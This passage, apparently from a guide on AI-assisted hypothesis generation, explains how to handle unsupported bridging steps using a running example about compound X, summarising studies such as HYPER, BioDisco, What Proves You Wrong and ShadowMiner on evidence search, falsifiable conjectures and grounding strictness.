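If two reviewers each miss 30% of unsupported steps and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 9%. With a correlation of 0.5 that share rises to about 20%, and with a correlation of 1 it is the full 30%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. The misses of two copies of one model are likely to have a correlation near 1. A model from another company may be a somewhat better second reviewer, though it will have learned from much of the same text. A person who knows the field, particularly how often results in cells carry over to patients, is probably a better choice than either model.

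Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 20% of the supported inferences by mistake, the two together will flag 36%. That rate is acceptable only if someone looks more closely at the evidence before rejecting a flagged inference.

Anyone who plans to use a model judge regularly should first test it as Cheng and colleagues did, on arguments from the same field. Twenty complete arguments, each paired with a copy that lacks a necessary premise, are enough to start. The judge should approve the originals and reject the copies, and both counts matter. Even a good result is imprecise with so few arguments. If the judge rejects 18 of the 20 incomplete copies, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

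## What to do with an unsupported step

Once a reviewer has found an unsupported step, someone has to decide what happens to the hypothesis. If the argument works without the step, the assistant can simply delete it. If the hypothesis depends on it, there are four possible responses:

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Search for the missing evidence | Somebody may have studied the question, and nobody has looked properly yet |
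| Narrow the claim | The premises support a weaker claim that is still useful |
| Keep the step as a labelled conjecture, with a test | Evidence is missing, and an affordable test could refute the step |
| Drop the hypothesis | Evidence refutes the step, or testing it would cost more than it is worth |

Searching usually comes first, because it is cheap and its result helps to choose among the other three.

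### Searching for the missing evidence

A search with the hypothesis's own keywords will often return the papers the assistant already has. The assistant can search better by working out what evidence should exist if the bridging claim is true, then looking for that evidence.

HYPER, a system from March 2026, does something similar for multiple-choice medical questions. It has no connection with HypER, which Vasu and colleagues trained on chains of papers. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER*, describe three steps:

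1. A language model picks a provisional answer. It also notes which facts would support that answer and which details separate it from its closest rivals.
2. The model writes three search queries. The *support* query looks for evidence for the provisional answer, the *distinction* query for criteria that separate the rivals, and the *feature* query for the meaning of important details in the question.
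3. The system retrieves five passages per query and merges them. The model then answers from these passages without seeing the provisional answer.

In one example, the model had to name the disease behind severe anaemia in a newborn. Evidence that a disease leads to severe anaemia isn't enough, because its symptoms might begin only later in life. HYPER's provisional answer was wrong. But the distinction and feature queries found passages about when symptoms begin, and the final answer was right.

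The table gives the average accuracy of four open models on two sets of medical questions:

| | MedQA | MMLU-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.0% | 78.6% |
| One search, using the question itself | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| HYPER | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| HYPER without the support query | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| HYPER without the distinction query | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| HYPER without the feature query | 73.0% | 80.5% |

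Ordinary retrieval gave worse results than no retrieval. Each of the three queries contributed to HYPER's gain. The gains tended to shrink with stronger models. The questions also came with a list of possible answers, which a researcher with a new hypothesis doesn't have.

The same idea can guide a search about compound X. For the first bridging claim, the assistant could use a support query to find patients who took compound X for any reason and had their protein P measured. A distinction query would cover the dose that patients tolerate and the concentration it produces, which helps separate an effect in a dish from one in a person. A feature query would cover how protein P normally rises and falls in patients. If the assistant found that compound X lowered protein P in the blood of patients with another disease, it could report that result, but it would still have no evidence that lowering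 the protein helps.

BioDisco uses criticism of a hypothesis to guide new searches. In *BIODISCO*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) describe a critic agent that scores each hypothesis for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. A reviewer agent then identifies weak points and chooses where to look next, in the literature or in a graph of known biomedical relations. A third agent rewrites the hypothesis, and the cycle repeats up to three times.

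In one case, BioDisco proposed that the receptor GPR153 promotes inflammation and thickening of the vessel wall after an injury. The critic scored this hypothesis 17 out of 20, and the reviewer asked for more detail about the mechanism. The revised version added an intermediate protein and two further pathways, which made it more specific but also added links that needed evidence.

Ke and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions on 100 topics, using a model to rate the hypotheses. Adding searches or revision improved the ratings for novelty and significance, and searches helped more, but neither clearly improved verifiability. Nine human experts also found the revised hypotheses more novel but not clearly more verifiable. None of the four rating criteria directly measures whether the evidence supports the inference, so these results don't show that the new searches repair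 unsupported steps.

BioDisco also got 82% to 90% of the relations right on 300 questions from TruthHypo, the benchmark behind KnowHD. Ke and colleagues left out the questions whose answer was "no relation", so the test could not show whether BioDisco proposes relations where none exist. They also let it search papers up to December 2024, and TruthHypo's relations date from 2024 onwards, so some answers may have been in the papers it read.

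### Searching for evidence against the step

Looking only for evidence that supports a hypothesis can leave its errors undetected. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asking them to discover it by testing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two, and tested only triples that fitted this guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These triples also followed the actual rule, which allowed any rising numbers, so people never learned that their guess was wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines the same tendency in language models by looking at which evidence a model selects while it explores a hypothesis.

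HYPER has this problem when its provisional answer is wrong, which happened in 27% of cases. The final answer repeated the mistake in 41.3% of those cases. Accuracy on these questions was 39.8%, slightly below the 41.9% of a method that rephrased the question in several ways. Removing the distinction query lowered HYPER's accuracy to 36.6%, so looking for what separates the rivals gave some protection.

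Telling a model to look for contrary evidence is less dependable. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this instruction on models that were given a hypothesis before they began searching. The instruction raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 23.0 percentage points and a GLM model's by 30.1, but it lowered a MiniMax model's by 10.5, even though the MiniMax model opened contrary sources more often.

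It is therefore safer to build the search for counterevidence into the procedure:

1. Before searching, write down which result would count against the bridging claim.
2. Search for that result in the words its authors would use. For compound X, these might be "no change in protein P", "discontinued" or "toxicity".
3. Run a neutral search as well, with the compound, the protein and "patients" but no direction of effect.
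4. Read equally far down each list of results, and record what each search found.
5. Check registers of clinical trials, because disappointing results often go unpublished.

If all of these searches find nothing, the claim becomes less likely, but how much less depends on whether anyone would have studied it. Suppose the first bridging claim has a 50% chance of being true. For a much-studied compound, a search might turn up apparent support 60% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The probability after finding no support is then

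(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

For an obscure compound, the chance of finding support might be only 5% if the step is true and 1% if it is false. Finding none would then lower the probability that the step is true only from 0.50 to 0.49.

### Narrowing the claim

Narrowing a claim means removing its dependence on the unsupported step. Adding "may" doesn't do this, because "compound X may treat this disease" still relies on both bridging claims. A narrower version is "compound X is worth testing in the mice that benefited from blocking protein P." This version doesn't depend on how patients respond, and an experiment would show directly whether compound X works in those mice.

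Whether narrowing a hypothesis improves it depends on who asked for it. A researcher who plans to work with mice loses little, but a doctor looking for a treatment gets almost nothing. Narrowing goes too far when it turns the hypothesis into a finding that already has full support, such as "Compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells."

Models have so far done poorly when asked to repair their own hypotheses. Choi added a repair stage to ShadowMiner and tried it on 34 hypotheses from three topics. The stage selected 12 weak ones and gave the model the reason for each poor evaluation. Only one of the 12 rewrites passed the checks and improved on the original. The model received no new papers, so it could not fill a gap in the evidence.

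### Keeping the step as a conjecture

If the evidence is missing and the broader claim is still interesting, the assistant can keep the step, call it a conjecture, and say what would refute it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, provide a form with six fields for this. For the first bridging claim about compound X, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap in the literature | We found no study that measured protein P in patients taking compound X. |
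| Hypothesis | At a dose patients tolerate, compound X halves protein P in the diseased tissue. |
| Smallest useful test | After safety studies, a randomised comparison with placebo in a small group of patients. |
| Deciding measurement | Protein P in tissue samples before and after treatment. |
| Supporting result | Protein P falls by at least half compared with placebo. |
| Refuting result | Protein P falls by clearly less than half. |

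The threshold of one half needs a justification, such as the amount of blocking that helped the mice. Researchers must also set it before the test, or they could call almost any fall a success. They must measure what the claim describes, so recording only symptoms would not be enough. A supporting result would establish only the first bridging claim. Testing the second would require a trial that measures the disease itself.

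Wang and colleagues had four models fill in the form for 200 small groups of AI papers, and a model judge compared the proposals. When the researchers deliberately spoiled the refuting result, the judge preferred the intact proposal in all 40 comparisons. Among unaltered proposals, the falsifiability ratings differed in only 33 of 180 judgements. The better proposals stood out mainly for their small, feasible tests and well-chosen measurements. Requiring a refuting result made the proposals easier to audit but did not improve the ideas, and nobody carried out the proposed tests.

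*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research assistants, similarly suggests registering testable claims in advance, together with a plan for verifying them.

### Dropping the hypothesis

Missing evidence alone is seldom a reason to drop a hypothesis, but evidence against a necessary step can be. Suppose the search finds a good trial in which another drug halved protein P in patients with this disease but did not help them. The second bridging claim is then probably false, and the assistant should write: "Lowering protein P did not help patients in a trial of another drug, so we no longer propose compound X for this purpose." The premises about cells and mice can stay.

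Before dropping any part of the hypothesis, the reader should check that the contrary result applies. A trial in patients with advanced disease, for instance, might provide little evidence about early treatment.

Cost is the other reason to stop. If a hypothesis has probability p of being true, confirming it would be worth V, and a reliable test costs c, then the test pays on average only if

p × V > c

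The earlier probability estimate for the whole argument about compound X was 0.21. At that probability, a confirmed result would have to be worth nearly five times the cost of the test to justify running it. This calculation ignores the value of a negative result, which could save other people from running the same test.

### The final wording for compound X

Suppose that the searches find nothing for or against either bridging claim, and that a test seems worth its cost. The assistant's original sentence was "The literature supports compound X as a treatment for this disease." The final version would be:

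> Compound X lowers protein P in cultured cells, and blocking protein P helps mice with this disease under one experimental condition. Patients with more of protein P are sicker, but this does not show that the protein makes them sick. We conjecture that compound X could slow the disease in patients. This assumes that it lowers protein P in patients and that lowering protein P helps them. We searched for evidence for and against both assumptions and found none. We would abandon the conjecture if protein P in the diseased tissue fell by clearly less than half at the highest dose patients tolerate.

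### Best-effort and hard grounding

Developers can also decide in advance how closely an assistant must keep to its sources. Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, distinguish three levels:

- Best-effort grounding: the model has the evidence in front of it but may ignore it or add to it.
- Soft grounding: training or revision discourages unsupported statements but does not prevent them.
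- Hard grounding: the system must support, cite, revise or withhold each claim.

All 13 main systems in their comparison use best-effort or soft grounding. Their example of hard grounding is GopherCite, an older system that backs its answers with quotations and declines to answer when it lacks evidence. They warn that hard grounding may leave more questions unanswered when the search fails or the automatic check makes a mistake. They found no study that changed only the strictness of grounding, so the benefits and drawbacks of stricter grounding are largely unmeasured.

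The sentences of a hypothesis don't all need the same grounding rule. Best-effort grounding would allow the assistant's original sentence about compound X, while hard grounding of every claim would block the conjecture even in the careful final version. A reasonable compromise is to apply hard grounding to the premises and allow unsupported bridging claims only if the assistant labels them as unsupported.

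### The dispute over strictness

Supporters of strict grounding argue that it filters out false hypotheses, and KnowHD's link between groundedness and accuracy is evidence for this. Critics reply that it favours obvious hypotheses. *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (2025) argues that models relying on established knowledge tend to propose small advances and neglect counterintuitive ideas.

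Two studies checked whether generated ideas resemble later papers. In one, *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 ideas with retrieved papers and 100 from only a topic name. All the retrieved papers were from before June 2023. Of the ideas written with them, 81% resembled at least one paper from the next 30 months, compared with 42% of the others. Among the retrieval-based ideas, those that a model judge rated more novel tended to score lower on a measure that combined resemblance to later papers with those papers' impact (a correlation of −0.29).

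This may mean that retrieval keeps ideas realistic, or only conventional. Jiang acknowledges that the method undervalues ideas that open new directions. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the "later" papers.

Choi ran a similar test on ShadowMiner, using nine AI topics and literature up to 1 January 2026. The system produced 103 hypotheses. OpenAI's o3 compared each hypothesis with up to five papers from roughly the next nine months, and counted a match if a paper took the same core approach to the same problem.

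| Hypotheses | Matched by a later paper |
|---|---|
| All | 40 of 103 (38.8%) |
| All, counting only matches with a reliable first publication date | 27 of 103 (26.2%) |
| All, counting only matches that GPT-5 confirmed | 18 of 103 (17.5%) |
| Those labelled "exists" | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Those labelled "new" | 24 of 71 (33.8%) |

The overall rate is uncertain, and Choi puts its plausible range at about 28% to 50%. Rates for individual topics ranged from 17% to 67%. GPT-5 rejected 22 of o3's 40 matches, and without human judgements nobody can tell which model was right. However, o3 found only one match when it compared the 103 hypotheses with papers on unrelated topics.

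The last two rows matter most for the dispute. Before the comparison with later papers, three models labelled hypotheses "exists" if similar work already covered them and "new" if not. The "exists" hypotheses had more matches, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). These rows exclude three hypotheses with an unclear label and eight affected by an error in publication dates.

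The "exists" label was also unstable. When o3 labelled the hypotheses again, it agreed with only 2 of the panel's 26 "exists" labels, but with 66 of its 74 "new" labels. One model on the panel came out in April 2026, so it may have known some of the later papers.

ShadowMiner's scores for its own hypotheses did not predict a match. In some topics the matched hypotheses had higher average scores, and in others the unmatched ones did. Groundedness is only one of five equal parts of the score, so this result doesn't show that groundedness alone is useless. Another part is novelty, which gives five points for "new" and one for "exists". This probably made the scores less predictive, because the "exists" hypotheses were matched more often.

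A later paper can match a hypothesis without showing that it is true. In Choi's test, o3 read only titles and abstracts and did not have to decide whether the approach had worked, so a paper reporting a failure could count as a match. By the same standard, the fish-oil trial would have matched Swanson's hypothesis even if fish oil had no effect. A hypothesis without a match may still be correct, because nobody may have tried the idea yet, or the search may have missed the paper. Ke and colleagues add that a hypothesis can be valuable even if it is later disproved.

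The higher rate for "exists" hypotheses is therefore compatible with both sides. Ideas close to earlier work may be right more often, or, as Choi suggests, busy fields may produce more papers.

Some researchers argue that loosely grounded ideas can be fruitful. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) describes a system in which one model speculates freely and others criticise its ideas with the help of web searches and filter them. The study compared six versions of this system in 180 runs on desalination and parliamentary deadlock. The full system produced more original ideas than a single prompt. But asking a model to revise its own answer produced the highest rate of ideas that were both novel and structurally sound, meaning specific, feasible, logically possible and not duplicates. Without web search, physically spectacular but poorly grounded proposals reappeared.

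Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that speculation is valuable only if criticism and evaluation follow. This conclusion is tentative because a model rated feasibility, a program measured originality by differences in wording, and nobody tested the ideas.

Reducing false statements doesn't always reduce creativity. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) tested three ways of making models more accurate. Having a model question and check its own draft generally increased the variety or originality of its output, by up to about 12%. A method that changes how the model chooses each word mostly reduced them, by up to about 8%. Retrieval, tested only on programming problems, had little consistent effect. All the tasks were programming problems or stories, so the results may not carry over to scientific hypotheses.

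The critics are right that requiring a source for every bridging step would rule out new hypotheses. But requiring sources for the premises does not rule them out, as Swanson's hypothesis shows.
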